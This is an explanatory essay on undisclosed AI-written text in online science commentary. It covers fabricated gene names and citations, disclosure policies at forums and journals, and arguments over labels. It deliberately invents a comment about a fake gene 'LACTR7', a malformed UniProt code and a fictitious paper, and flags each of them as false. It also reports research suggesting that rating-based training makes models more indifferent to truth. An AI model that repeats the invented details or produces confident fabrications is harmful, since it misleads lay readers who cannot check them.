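# Undisclosed AI-Written Text in Online Science Commentary

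## What undisclosed AI-written text in science commentary looks like

Undisclosed AI-written text is writing that someone posts without saying that its wording came mainly from a language model. It turns up in science commentary, which is public writing about science outside the journals: blog posts, newsletters, forum threads and the comments beneath them. Some of this AI-written text is accurate, but some contains gene names, protein descriptions, database codes and references that don't match anything real. Writers, moderators and researchers disagree about how to handle it.

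Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models. A language model learns statistical patterns in which words tend to follow which from a vast body of text, then writes by predicting one likely word at a time. Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer, which reduces errors, but the prediction step doesn't check that a thing exists. When a sentence about genetics needs a gene name, the model supplies something that looks like a gene name. The name is likely to be right for a well-studied gene. When no gene has that name, it is a fabrication, meaning a specific detail produced by a model that corresponds to nothing real.

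The more common word, "hallucination", has a broader meaning. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. That was a hallucination in the usual loose sense, although a person had written the joke and the model only repeated it.

A fabrication also differs from a lie and from an honest slip. A liar believes one thing and states another. Someone who types MCM5 for the gene MCM6 has the right gene in mind and will correct the error when asked. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, argues that errors from language models fit neither description. Shao defines misinformation as anything that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, which includes deliberate falsehoods. Hallucinations are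 a distinct kind because the model has no belief to misreport and no aim to mislead. Shao arranges the kinds on a ring by how much human agency each involves. Deliberate deception and badly written prompts involve the most, falsehoods that arise from well-meant safety settings involve less, and hallucinations involve the least. The distinction matters for remedies because researchers designed fact-checking and accuracy reminders with human sources in mind.

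The scheme fits a chatbot's answer to its own user better than it fits a comment thread, where a person who posts the answer under their own name becomes a human communicator. That person may sincerely believe in the invented gene, in which case nobody has lied about genetics. But they know that they did not write the words, and their readers don't. Disclosure, meaning the author's own statement of how they used AI, would tell readers this, though it would not necessarily correct the false claim about the gene.

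### One real gene

Genetics is prone to this sort of error because so much of its real vocabulary looks like code. The gene LCT, for example, carries the instructions for lactase, the enzyme in the small intestine that splits milk sugar into two smaller sugars the body can absorb, according to *LCT gene*, a plain-language page from the US National Institutes of Health. In most people the gene becomes less active after infancy, which is why many adults have trouble with milk.

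LCT is the gene's official symbol. HGNC, the committee that names human genes, approves a unique symbol for each known gene. It has approved almost 43,000, around 19,000 of them for genes that code for proteins. LCT also has identifiers, codes that each point to one database entry. *LCT lactase*, the gene's record at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), lists HGNC:6530 for the gene and P09848, from the protein database UniProt, for the protein.

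The protein's function also has a code. The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary, an official list of terms, each with a code made up of the letters GO and seven digits. "Lactase activity" is GO:0000016. Medicine has a similar list, SNOMED CT. One example from SNOMED's own guide is 22298006, the code for myocardial infarction, or heart attack.

Biologists put these pieces together in annotations, recorded statements of what a gene or protein is or does. Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* requires at least four parts: the gene product, the term, a reference, and a code for the type of evidence. Here is one of LCT's, from the Alliance of Genome Resources, which pools data from several genetic databases:

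LCT | GO:0000016, lactase activity | IDA | PMID:12594539

IDA stands for "inferred from direct assay", which means somebody measured the activity in a laboratory. The last number leads to the paper where they reported it. Other codes indicate weaker evidence, such as similarity to another gene's sequence. Gene Ontology also checks that all identifiers are valid and that no annotation cites a retracted paper.

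People's DNA can differ at single letters, and geneticists give each such variant a number beginning with "rs". UCSC Genome Browser's *Lactase Persistence*, a teaching page from the University of California, Santa Cruz, covers rs4988235, a change from C to T that lets many people of European descent keep digesting milk as adults. The variant lies in MCM6, the gene next to LCT, in a stretch of DNA that helps switch LCT on. Its location outside LCT can confuse newcomers.

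### A constructed comment

The comment below is an invented example, and its false details are deliberate. It imitates a reply to a blog post about milk and human evolution.

Undisclosed AI-written commentary can present false claims in a friendly, well-sourced style, as in this made-up example: "Great post! One thing worth adding: lactase persistence isn't only about LCT itself. The key variant, rs4988235, sits in LACTR7, a neighbouring gene that encodes a casein-sensing receptor in the gut lining (UniProt Q7LR4X). Direct assays show that this receptor keeps lactase switched on for as long as there is dairy in the diet, which is why people who give up milk often can't go back to it (Oyelaran-Marsh et al., 2021, *Annals of Dietary Genomics*)." The variant is actually in MCM6, a gene involved in DNA replication, and it affects lactase production by regulating LCT. Lactase persistence doesn't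 depend on continuing to eat dairy, and the comment's receptor gene, database entry and cited paper are fictitious.

| In the comment | What a lay reader sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Lactase persistence "isn't only about LCT itself" | A correction from someone who knows more than the blogger | Fair enough: the variant lies outside LCT |
| rs4988235 | A precise technical code | Real, and it does bear on digesting milk in adulthood |
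| LACTR7 | A gene name like any other | There is no such gene. The variant lies in MCM6 |
| "a casein-sensing receptor", with "direct assays" | What the protein does, and word that somebody measured it | An imitation annotation. With no gene there is no protein, and nothing to assay |
| UniProt Q7LR4X | A database entry that anyone could look up | No such entry can exist |
| Giving up milk switches lactase off | The useful part, and perhaps something they have noticed themselves | The explanation depends entirely on the invented receptor. NIH describes a gradual decline in LCT activity after infancy |
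| Oyelaran-Marsh et al., 2021 | A source | The author, the paper and the journal are all invented |

The UniProt code, Q7LR4X, has an invalid format. Bioregistry's *Identifier Standards*, part of a catalogue of database codes and their formats, gives the pattern for UniProt codes, and every code that fits it ends in a digit. Q7LR4X ends in a letter, so a simple program could reject it without consulting UniProt. If the last character were a 5, the format would be valid, and someone would have to look the code up to learn whether the entry exists and, if it does, whether it has anything to do with milk.

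The true details probably make the false ones more dangerous. A careful reader might search for rs4988235, find plenty of pages on lactase persistence, and reasonably conclude that the commenter knows the subject. To catch the false details, that reader would need to know that there is an official list of human genes and that a real gene called LACTR7 would be on it. The commenter's tone may also make the false details more believable. Shao suggests that fluent, authoritative prose makes hallucinations credible, but calls this speculative and in need of testing.

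### Which uses of AI are in dispute

Few people object to most uses of language models for writing. The EA Forum (2026), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, recommends asking a model for feedback on a draft. It also suggests that non-native speakers have a model point out grammatical mistakes, which they then correct themselves, and that writers use one to find statistics, provided they check the sources. LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers post, adopted a similar policy in March 2026. It allows light edits, as well as facts and arguments found with a model's help, as long as writers put them in their own words.

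In heavier uses, the model writes the sentences. Someone may dictate a post and have a model turn the recording into prose, write in Portuguese and have a model translate it, or write in halting English and have a model redraft the whole thing. Others go back and forth with a model, from unstructured spoken notes to bullet points to an essay and back to bullet points, until they can't tell which words are their own. In the most extreme case, someone asks for a thoughtful reply to a blog post and pastes in whatever the model produces.

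LessWrong counts text as model output if a model wrote it, even if a person then revised it, or if a person wrote it and a model "substantially" revised it. The moderators defined "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." In the discussion that followed, one of them said that suggested changes to scattered sentences are fine, but rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is not.

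Even so, it wasn't always clear how the policy applied. One established author said they dictate a rough draft, give Google's Gemini the audio and samples of their past writing, and edit the result. They had thought the policy required them to mark entire posts, including several widely read ones. The moderators replied that transcription was different, and that such posts needed no mark if the editing afterwards was light.

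The dispute concerns heavier AI use, where the wording came mainly from a model, whether or not a person went over it afterwards. Translation is a harder case to classify because the words come from the model but the claims come from the original text, so the model is presumably less likely to introduce an invented gene. The EA Forum advises non-native speakers who accept a full redraft to put a note at the top.

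People can also repeat a chatbot's fabrications in their own words. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about lactase, believes the answer, and writes a comment based on it without copying the text. The comment still contains the invented gene LACTR7, but LessWrong's definition would not count it as model output. A commenter on the EA Forum objected to drawing the line at drafting for this reason, saying that it misses people who defer to faulty AI research and catches people who checked everything and worked hard on the prose with a model's help. A rule about who chose the words therefore only roughly screens out invented genes. Many who favour such rules also want them because they care whose thoughts they are reading.

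### No editor, and often no name

An editor and outside reviewers normally read a journal article before it is published, and it carries its authors' names and institutions. Commentary gets much less review, and its writers are identified much less often. Some forums screen newcomers. LessWrong's moderators, for example, review a new user's submissions before they go live. On many blogs, a comment appears as soon as it is submitted, often under a pseudonym, and nobody runs a check like Gene Ontology's, which confirms that all identifiers are valid.

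Readers are also in a weaker position. Gorman points out in *Large Language Models for Augmented Reading* that much specialist research takes expertise the public lacks, so most people learn about science through summaries and news. Gorman's main example is a June 2023 preprint, a paper released before peer review, on millipedes in Africa. Scholars soon noticed that its reference list credited them with papers they had never written. They could catch the false references because they knew their own work. The LACTR7 comment has no such safeguard because an invented author cannot object.

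Formal publication is no guarantee either, and machine-made papers got into print long before chatbots. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that fills a hand-written grammar with random computer-science jargon and adds graphs and citations. On their page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, they give the aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". That April a conference accepted one of the papers without review, as MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* recounts. Other people then used the program in earnest, and two large publishers, IEEE and Springer, eventually removed more than 120 SCIgen papers. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) looked for more and studied 243, from 19 publishers, which had retracted or quietly removed only 46. A computer scientist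 would have recognized a SCIgen paper as gibberish within a paragraph, so these papers presumably lasted because nobody competent read them. The LACTR7 comment is coherent, so it could easily go undetected even by someone who read it.

Views on how to handle AI-written text fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that readers want the thoughts of a person who stands behind the words, so AI-written text should be labeled or kept out. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) makes the starkest case for this view. The second holds that the content's accuracy is what matters, and that whoever posts it should be responsible for all of it, however they produced it. The third wants platforms and software to apply the labels. The EA Forum has done this since July 2026, using an automatic scan that sorts posts into four bands, from no label to "~Entirely AI Written".

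## The case for marking or excluding AI-written text

On the strictest view, anyone who posts in public owes readers either their own words or a clear mark that the words came from a model. Its defenders treat commentary as testimony, meaning statements that a person offers as what they believe and will answer for. An essayist who posts as TsviBT gave the fullest version in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. It has four steps:

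1. When people share words, readers care about the thinking that produced them, even more than about the words.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it.
3. So it can't do the job in communication that a person's text does.
4. So nobody should share it as if someone wrote it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT thinks that a person who asserts something promises, in effect, that they mean it, that it is relevant, that they have good reason to believe it, and that they will keep thinking about it if challenged. Readers rely on these promises when they ask what a term means or what the writer is least sure of, and when they keep a rough mental record of who has been right about what. A writer caught in an error can admit it, but can't then claim the post was never serious. TsviBT even values text that is literally wrong if a person was struggling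 to express something true, because others may work out what they meant.

All this applies better to a forum with regulars than to the comments under a popular blog, where many people post once under a name nobody will see again. Those people have little to lose whether or not they use a chatbot, but they can still answer a question.

The second step drew the most criticism. One commenter pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard science problem, wrote code, showed its work and corrected itself, which looks much like investigation. TsviBT answered that the essay meant investigation that produces new concepts. Another commenter thought that talking to a model contradicts the premise. TsviBT granted that models may well have whatever internal states they need for grammar or for the fact that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but argued that they lack the deeper process that generates concepts. This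 claim is hard to test, and because the premise is about the models of 2025, anyone who relies on it has to defend it again as models improve.

The conclusion also applies only to text passed off as a person's, so a poster could still share a chatbot's answer if they clearly marked it as one. TsviBT's argument against posting such text at all has three cases. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't checked, they shouldn't post it. If they have checked it thoroughly, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no reason to post it. The second case is weak, because a person can spend a day verifying a claim about lactase and still write poor English.

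### An argument that doesn't need a view on machine minds

A reader replied to TsviBT's essay that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the poster's own testimony. LessWrong's moderators based their March 2026 policy on much the same idea. They credited the essay but held that nobody needs to be confident of its second step, because it is enough that someone other than the poster produced the text.

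They compared undisclosed AI-written text to plagiarism. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. Suppose a reader asks why the poster is so confident of some claim. The poster rereads the sentence, which they didn't write, and finds they aren't confident of it at all.

This version is stronger because it depends only on a gap between what the text says and what the poster would defend. A poster who has gone through every sentence and would defend each one has no reason to worry about the question, and a LessWrong moderator told a worried author more or less that. So the argument supports a rule that people must be able to defend what they post, and who chose the words is only a proxy for that.

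One author proposed dropping the proxy and letting people declare that they stand by the text. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard, but said that people, including well-regarded users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. One example came from another writer in the discussion, who was happy with a long series that they had dictated and had Claude clean up. Two-thirds of the way through, they hadn't noticed the model adding or dropping any points. They later reported that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that they were rewriting everything by hand, and they ended up replacing almost all of the text. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had been too sketchy for other readers to follow.

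A second LessWrong moderator worried less about false statements beginning with "I" than about the implicit vouching in any post. In this moderator's view, anyone who posts a statement implies that it is interesting and belongs in the conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. The computer company Oxide makes a related point in its guidance on language models: readers used to be able to presume that the writer had worked harder than they would. A chatbot can produce a paragraph about a milk gene in seconds, while a conscientious reader might need half an hour to find out that the gene isn't there.

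This argument comes closest of the three to justifying exclusion, because a mark can't give readers back time they have already spent. But a mark does let them skip the text, and the moderator who raised the point wanted model text to look like a quotation and didn't ask for a ban. Someone who quotes a passage takes responsibility for choosing it without claiming to have thought of it.

### Why the person matters more to lay readers

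Philosophers studied this kind of dependence long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how people can reasonably believe things for which they have no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. His answer is that a lay person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The lay person's reasons are that the expert has done the necessary inquiry and knows the subject, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

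Such chains can be long, since B may trust C, who trusts A, but Hardwig insists that a sound chain must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind the real annotation for lactase activity ends in a paper by people who measured the enzyme. In the constructed comment about milk, the reader trusts the commenter, the commenter appears to trust Oyelaran-Marsh, and Oyelaran-Marsh appears to have run the assays. Nobody in that chain has evidence, because the commenter did no inquiry and Oyelaran-Marsh doesn't exist.

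Hardwig also noticed that doubts about a speaker's honesty or motives carry more weight when a lay person raises them than when an expert does. Experts can catch a biased colleague by testing the argument, but lay people mostly can't, so they have to rely heavily on what they know about the speaker. This is probably the best reply to the claim that only the content matters. A geneticist can judge the content of the milk comment and hardly needs to know who or what wrote it, but most of the blog's readers do.

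Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Soft bullshit involves only that indifference, while hard bullshit also involves misleading people about what the speaker is doing. They were confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but more tentative about the hard kind, which may require intentions. They also suggested that a person who uses a chatbot to produce such text wants to convince others that an interested and attentive agent wrote it. That description closely fits undisclosed posting, whether or not software can have intentions.

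Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that indifference to the truth isn't enough to make someone a bullshitter. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth and isn't bullshitting. Routledge also disputes that models are simply indifferent, since a device can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. Experiments support treating indifference as a matter of degree. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index of it and reported that a common training method, which uses people's ratings to steer the model's answers, made the problem significantly worse.

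Routledge seems right that a model can pass on evidence that people gathered and wrote down. But someone who steers by a compass knows they are using one and can learn where it is unreliable. One of Routledge's readers pointed out that compasses become erratic near the pole; models are likewise less dependable on obscure genes than on well-known ones. The reader of an undisclosed AI-written comment thinks it comes from someone with first-hand knowledge. The compass comparison therefore supports marking AI-written text, but gives no reason to exclude it.

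### Objections

TsviBT argues that it matters whether a person or a model wrote a paragraph, even if the words are identical, because the right way to interpret a text depends on the process behind it. In a later exchange, TsviBT compared this to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door, reveals a goat and offers a switch. The contestant sees the same thing however the host chose the door, but the odds differ. Switching wins two times in three if the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, but only half the time if the host opened a door at random and happened to find a goat.

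A geneticist is unlikely to mention a gene called LACTR7 without having come across it, so the name in a geneticist's comment is good evidence that the gene exists. The same name in AI-written text is much weaker evidence, because a model may produce a plausible name whether or not the gene exists. Whether a person or a model wrote the text therefore matters unless readers can check it without relying on its source.

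Readers can sometimes check a post's claims without relying on whoever wrote it. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined one post containing a 2,000-digit exception that anyone could easily verify, and another containing Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model had produced both posts, the first would be just as valuable, but the second would be worthless.

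Supporters of the strict view have to concede the first case. Science commentary usually falls between the two cases. Anyone who knows where to look can check whether LACTR7 exists, but a claim that begins "Direct assays show" is closer to the veterans' accounts, because it reports what somebody saw in a laboratory and few readers could repeat the work.

Some people accept ghostwriting, but mostly where the audience expects it, as with a president's speeches, and nobody expects it in a comment thread. Another commenter on the essay thought paying a person to expand a rough draft would be nearly as objectionable as using a chatbot, and had never become a problem only because ghostwriters cost so much more.

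Most people listed as authors on a scientific paper don't write it, so papers look like a better precedent. Hardwig discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how a given number in it was obtained. But the few who drafted it had worked most closely with the data, and the whole team then met to argue over the substance. Although the signatories depended on one another, each part of the paper had someone who could answer for it, which may not be true of a pasted comment.

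The most serious objection is that most real use is mixed. Few people who care about their writing paste in a chatbot's answer untouched. The LessWrong user Buck published a post that Claude had helped to write, and a reader worried about its personal passages, including one about being happily unsupervised online as a teenager. Buck then released the original draft, which contained those passages word for word. They were honest, but readers couldn't have known that from the finished post alone. A LessWrong moderator similarly rejected tagging posts by their degree of AI involvement, because "50% AI written" doesn't tell anyone which of the feelings and surprises in a post are real.

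Even light AI editing can change what a text says. Leibo, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took essays that people had written by 2021, before chatbots were widespread, and had models revise them in response to expert feedback. Even when told to edit only grammar, the models significantly changed the meaning. In a separate experiment, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. A writer who asks only for grammar fixes may therefore post a milder opinion than the one they hold.

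These findings justify some suspicion of mixed text, but they don't show where a rule should set its cutoff. TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens the more a person changes the model's text. A rule still needs a cutoff, and some careful writers will fail to meet it.

### What the milk comment implies about its poster

The constructed comment never describes the person who posted it, but readers would still draw conclusions about that person. "Great post!" suggests that the commenter read the post and liked it. "One thing worth adding" suggests that someone who knows the subject chose this point. The UniProt code implies a visit to a database, and the citation implies that the commenter has at least seen the paper. If the commenter asked a chatbot for a thoughtful reply and pasted in the result, all of these conclusions are wrong. A rule against false statements beginning with "I" wouldn't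 cover any of them, which is a good reason to take the moderator's point about vouching seriously.

Suppose the chatbot had got everything right, naming MCM6 and citing a real paper. The reader would learn something true about lactase but would still be wrong about the poster. TsviBT's argument would still apply. Under LessWrong's weaker argument, the objection would depend on whether the poster could handle a follow-up question, such as how anyone knows that a variant inside MCM6 acts on the neighboring gene. A poster who had read the comment carefully and thought it worth adding would have met the vouching argument's standard. A reader who only wanted to know about milk would have lost very little, though they might then trust the same poster's next comment about genetics.

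## The case for judging the content and holding the author responsible

A rule that people must be able to defend what they post doesn't need to mention AI. Harlan Krumholz, a professor of medicine at Yale, edits the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) on roughly that basis, and explained why in a 2026 editorial, *AI in medical writing: why JACC does not require disclosure*. Authors don't have to report that a model helped with the writing, but they remain responsible for whatever they publish. The policy rests on a distinction between models that help with the writing, which are tools, and models that help conduct the research, which are methods that authors must report. Cademartiri (2026) endorses this distinction in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*.

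Few medical journals agree. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of the 97 neurology journals with guidance on AI required authors to disclose its use. JACC itself seems to have changed its position, since the American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) cited JACC's policy as an example of required disclosure. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced that two biomedical journals would now print an explicit AI statement in every paper, with no penalty for using AI.

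Krumholz's distinction wouldn't excuse the constructed comment about milk. Cardiology researchers bring their own data to a paper, and the model helps them describe it. In the milk comment, the model supplied the gene, the receptor, the assays and the citation, which is much closer to doing the research than to polishing the prose. If JACC's rule applied to blogs, a geneticist could have a model tidy up a reply without saying so, but someone who got the biology from a chatbot would be expected to disclose it.

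### What a disclosure leaves unchecked

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, backed the editorial even though he requires disclosures from his own students at the University of Virginia. His main point is that an editor who knows an author used AI still doesn't know whether the conclusions follow from the results, and has to check the evidence and references either way. If the milk comment had opened with "written with ChatGPT", LACTR7 would be just as fictitious, and readers would still have to look up the gene to find out whether it exists.

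Stefanacci, in *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, would have editors drop the yes-or-no question about AI and ask authors, "Can you defend the accuracy and integrity of everything you have signed?" (Stefanacci's own article ends by saying that AI tools helped to produce it.)

Turner also says, without giving figures, that people cite the wrong paper or set up a statistical model badly at least as often as AI does. Even if he is right, people and AI make different kinds of errors. A researcher who cites the wrong paper has probably cited one that exists, and a reader who follows the reference will soon see the mismatch.

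His argument about enforcement is better. A detector, meaning software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it, can't reconstruct how somebody worked, so it can't show that a person got the whole argument from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence themselves. Authors who follow the rule therefore have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones leave the disclosure box blank. The EA Forum saw something like this before it dropped compulsory disclosure in July 2026. People who had used AI only for research wrote disclosures they didn't need, while some low-effort AI posts opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited the text.

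Disclosure may also hurt honest authors if readers think less of work once they learn that AI was involved. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that authors may worry that reviewers will mark down a polished manuscript with an AI disclosure, but also that important data in awkward English will make an editor wonder why they didn't use AI. Journals rarely say how they weigh AI disclosures or awkward English.

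All this is a good reason not to rely on disclosure to catch cheats, but a weaker reason to abolish it, because many useful rules bind mainly honest people. Journals still ask for conflict-of-interest statements even though, as a veterinary journal's co-editor-in-chief points out in *Putting the pencil down*, editors can't verify them any more than they can verify what authors say about AI.

Turner also expects disclosure rules to become less useful over time. He describes AI help that increases in small steps, from fixing a typo, which nobody would declare, through correcting grammar, shortening a sentence, tightening an argument and reordering paragraphs, to writing the whole discussion section. Reasonable people will disagree about where disclosure should begin. Once most writing involves some AI, as he expects, readers will learn very little from a plain "yes" to the question of whether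 AI was used.

### Checked facts in a model's words

A rule about wording misses anyone who repeats a chatbot's LACTR7 error in their own words, as an EA Forum commenter implies in objecting to drawing the line at drafting. It also catches careful people. Someone might read the NIH page on LCT and the UCSC page on the variant, ask a model to write up the answer, and confirm every statement in it. A moderator applying the rule would flag that reply even though it misinforms nobody.

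Another commenter replied that good ideas are only half of what they want from a forum, and the other half is contact with other people's minds. They thought votes could sort good arguments from bad but couldn't show who wrote them. This is a reason to want AI-written text marked, but it is unrelated to the problem of invented genes.

A marking rule could still help with accuracy if such careful posters are rare. The EA Forum's moderators say that fully AI-written text is "overwhelmingly likely" to be low-quality or off-topic. That is their impression of one forum, and they say it may change, but it suggests that for now a post's wording is some indication of how careful the poster was.

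Writers working in a second language have the strongest complaint about labels. Cademartiri points out that native speakers have fluent English without effort, whereas a colleague who gets it from a model may have to attach a label. A biochemist in São Paulo who has worked on lactase for years but writes English slowly, for example, would get the same label as somebody who pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it. The medical editors' committee ICMJE accepts in *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* that AI can be very helpful to such authors, but still wants them to disclose it.

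Commenters on the EA Forum had two replies. One commenter would rather read a writer's own thoughts, with some odd word choices, than a mix of those thoughts and similar ideas that aren't the writer's. This preference has some support, because Leibo and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. The biochemist would notice if a model altered a claim about lactase, but she might miss a change in how confident the English sounds. The other reply was that the internet has so much AI-written spam that readers who recognize the style will assume the worst, so a short note explaining the translation protects the writer. That seems right for readers who can recognize the style and are willing to read on.

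In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern proposed a standard for LessWrong based on the work a person has put in. Anyone can post a model's output, unedited and in a quotation block, as a sample of what the model writes. If they post it unmarked, as their own contribution, they must first improve it. They should check that the references exist and support the claims, that the text makes sense as a whole, and that any edits the model made to their draft improved it. Gwern's reason is that readers have chatbots too, so a person who only copies an answer has given them nothing they couldn't have got for themselves and has wasted the time they spent finding that out. Gwern would downvote and ban people who do this.

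A poster who followed this standard would have searched for Oyelaran-Marsh et al., found nothing, and deleted the sentence or the whole comment. The standard also needs no detector, because a reference to a journal that doesn't exist shows that nobody checked it, whoever wrote the sentence. But moderators can enforce the standard only after someone notices the fabrication, and until then only the poster judges whether the text is good enough. LessWrong adopted a similar policy in March 2025 and turned to marking a year later. Its moderators remarked that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand by a text, and the same problem applies here.

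### A proof checker for mathematics, and for genes

In mathematics, models can get difficult technical material right. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts describes colleagues who had models solve problems within the colleagues' own expertise, then wrote up the results as readable papers with adequate citations. She would have called the papers "nice" or even "good" if they had appeared a year earlier.

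Those colleagues knew their subjects, so they could catch a bad proof. She contrasts them with the developer of an AI-written program for solving optimization problems. In her view, the developer had tuned the program on the same problems used to test it, which made its impressive benchmark results invalid.

Some proofs can be checked by a computer, so readers don't have to trust the author or the model. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says in English. After that, the theorem is equally well established whether a person or a model found the proof.

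A claim about a gene has no single equivalent. It has several partial checks, and each leaves something for the next:

| Check | How to do it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a valid format | Run a simple program | The entry may not exist |
| The gene or entry exists | Look it up in HGNC or UniProt | It may have nothing to do with the claim |
| The recorded function matches the claim | Compare the claim with the gene's annotations | The record may be incomplete |
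| The cited paper supports the claim | Read the paper | The experiment may have been poor, or other work may contradict it |

The first two would be enough to reject the constructed comment, because Q7LR4X has an impossible format and HGNC has no LACTR7. A better fabrication might say that MCM6 makes lactase and cite GO:0000016, the code for lactase activity. Both the gene and the code are real, so a program that only checked whether they exist would accept the comment. Someone would have to read the annotations to see that lactase activity belongs to LCT. Even then, a missing annotation doesn't prove a claim false, since it may only mean that nobody has studied the question.

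Unlike a proof checker, which checks a whole argument, biological databases mostly cover only the names in it. The comment's advice about milk, for example, has no code to look up. No database has an entry for "people who give up milk often can't go back to it", so somebody has to find and understand the relevant research.

The names would still be worth checking. A blog or forum could ask everyone, whether or not they used AI, to link each gene symbol and database code to its official entry. This would take an honest commenter a minute or two, and anyone trying to link LACTR7 would find no entry for it.

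### Why reviewers want to know

Judging the content works only if somebody competent reads it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obvious, but the rest were harder to spot. One got positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission and were testing whether a generated paper could get past human referees.

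SODA already had a disclosure rule, which Kretschmer calls uselessly vague. He says authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few who followed it gave enough detail to help. He concludes that conferences need compulsory, detailed disclosure. Turner could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, since people who don't read their own paper are unlikely to fill in a longer form truthfully. But the case also counts against Turner's confidence that reviewers will check the evidence, because the conference didn't require them to read beyond the first ten pages.

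Ralf Jung (2026) gave the clearest reason for wanting to know whether a model wrote a paper, in the thread *AI-generated conference submissions* on a mailing list for researchers in programming-language theory. He argued that people and models make different kinds of mistakes, so a reviewer who knows that a model wrote a paper can concentrate on the parts most likely to be wrong, since nobody has time to check everything from scratch. He added that machine-checked proofs would help even more.

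Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, makes a similar case for the medical publisher JMIR. Reviewers have limited time, and they can use it better if authors say what they used AI for, where they used it, and who verified the results. She sees little value in blanket statements. She also agrees with Krumholz that authors stay fully accountable and that AI used in the research belongs in the methods section.

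Mathematicians are reaching similar conclusions. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI, but would still have authors disclose each substantial use and what it was for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. Huiberts thinks that saying a model proved three lemmas only distributes credit, and that authors should describe their methods at length. Much of the disagreement is therefore about help with wording. Krumholz and Leung both want authors to report AI use when it supplies the substance.

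### When the reader is a layperson

Jung's argument depends on the reader being able to act on the information. If a reviewer learns that a model wrote the second lemma, they can check that lemma line by line. A lay reader who learns that a model wrote the milk comment can only look up each name (if they know where), skip the comment, or trust all of it a little less, including the true part about rs4988235.

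A specific disclosure would be more useful to readers than a general one. For example, "A chatbot gave me the name of this gene and I haven't looked it up" identifies the part to doubt. But anyone careful enough to write that note could have looked up the gene in about the same time.

One EA Forum commenter compared AI labels to ingredient lists on packaged food. Another replied that people need those lists because they can't tell what is in food by looking at it, whereas everything in a piece of writing is on the page. But most readers of the milk comment couldn't tell a real gene from an invented one by reading it. The case for judging content alone is therefore weaker in public commentary than in a journal.

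Responsibility is also harder to assign there. JACC's authors sign their names, and the journal can question them before publication and retract the paper afterwards. The person who wrote the milk comment may have used a pseudonym and posted only once. An EA Forum commenter who wanted people to answer for their posts, however much AI they had used, wondered whether the forum should ban anonymous users. A ban would also shut out patients who don't want to discuss their illness under their own name, and junior researchers who want to criticize senior ones anonymously.

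Gwern's downvotes and bans are a milder sanction, and probably enough for regulars who value their standing. They do little about someone who comments once and never returns. In that case, only the blogger is left to act as editor, checking the comment and correcting or deleting it. A geneticist who blogs about milk could do that in a few minutes, but an enthusiast might miss any errors and thank the commenter for the extra detail.

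## The case for labels set by platforms and tools

The third view is appealing because disclosure and checking both rely on the poster, and somebody who pastes in a chatbot's answer to look knowledgeable is unlikely to do either. An enthusiast who can't tell LACTR7 from a real gene could still run software on the comment, or post on a platform that scans every comment automatically.

A label set by software doesn't depend on posters admitting that they used AI. It also treats them more evenly than a disclosure rule, which marks only the honest ones. A scan like the EA Forum's applies the same test to regulars, newcomers and pseudonyms that appear only once. The label can warn readers before they spend half an hour looking up an invented detail, such as a gene that doesn't exist.

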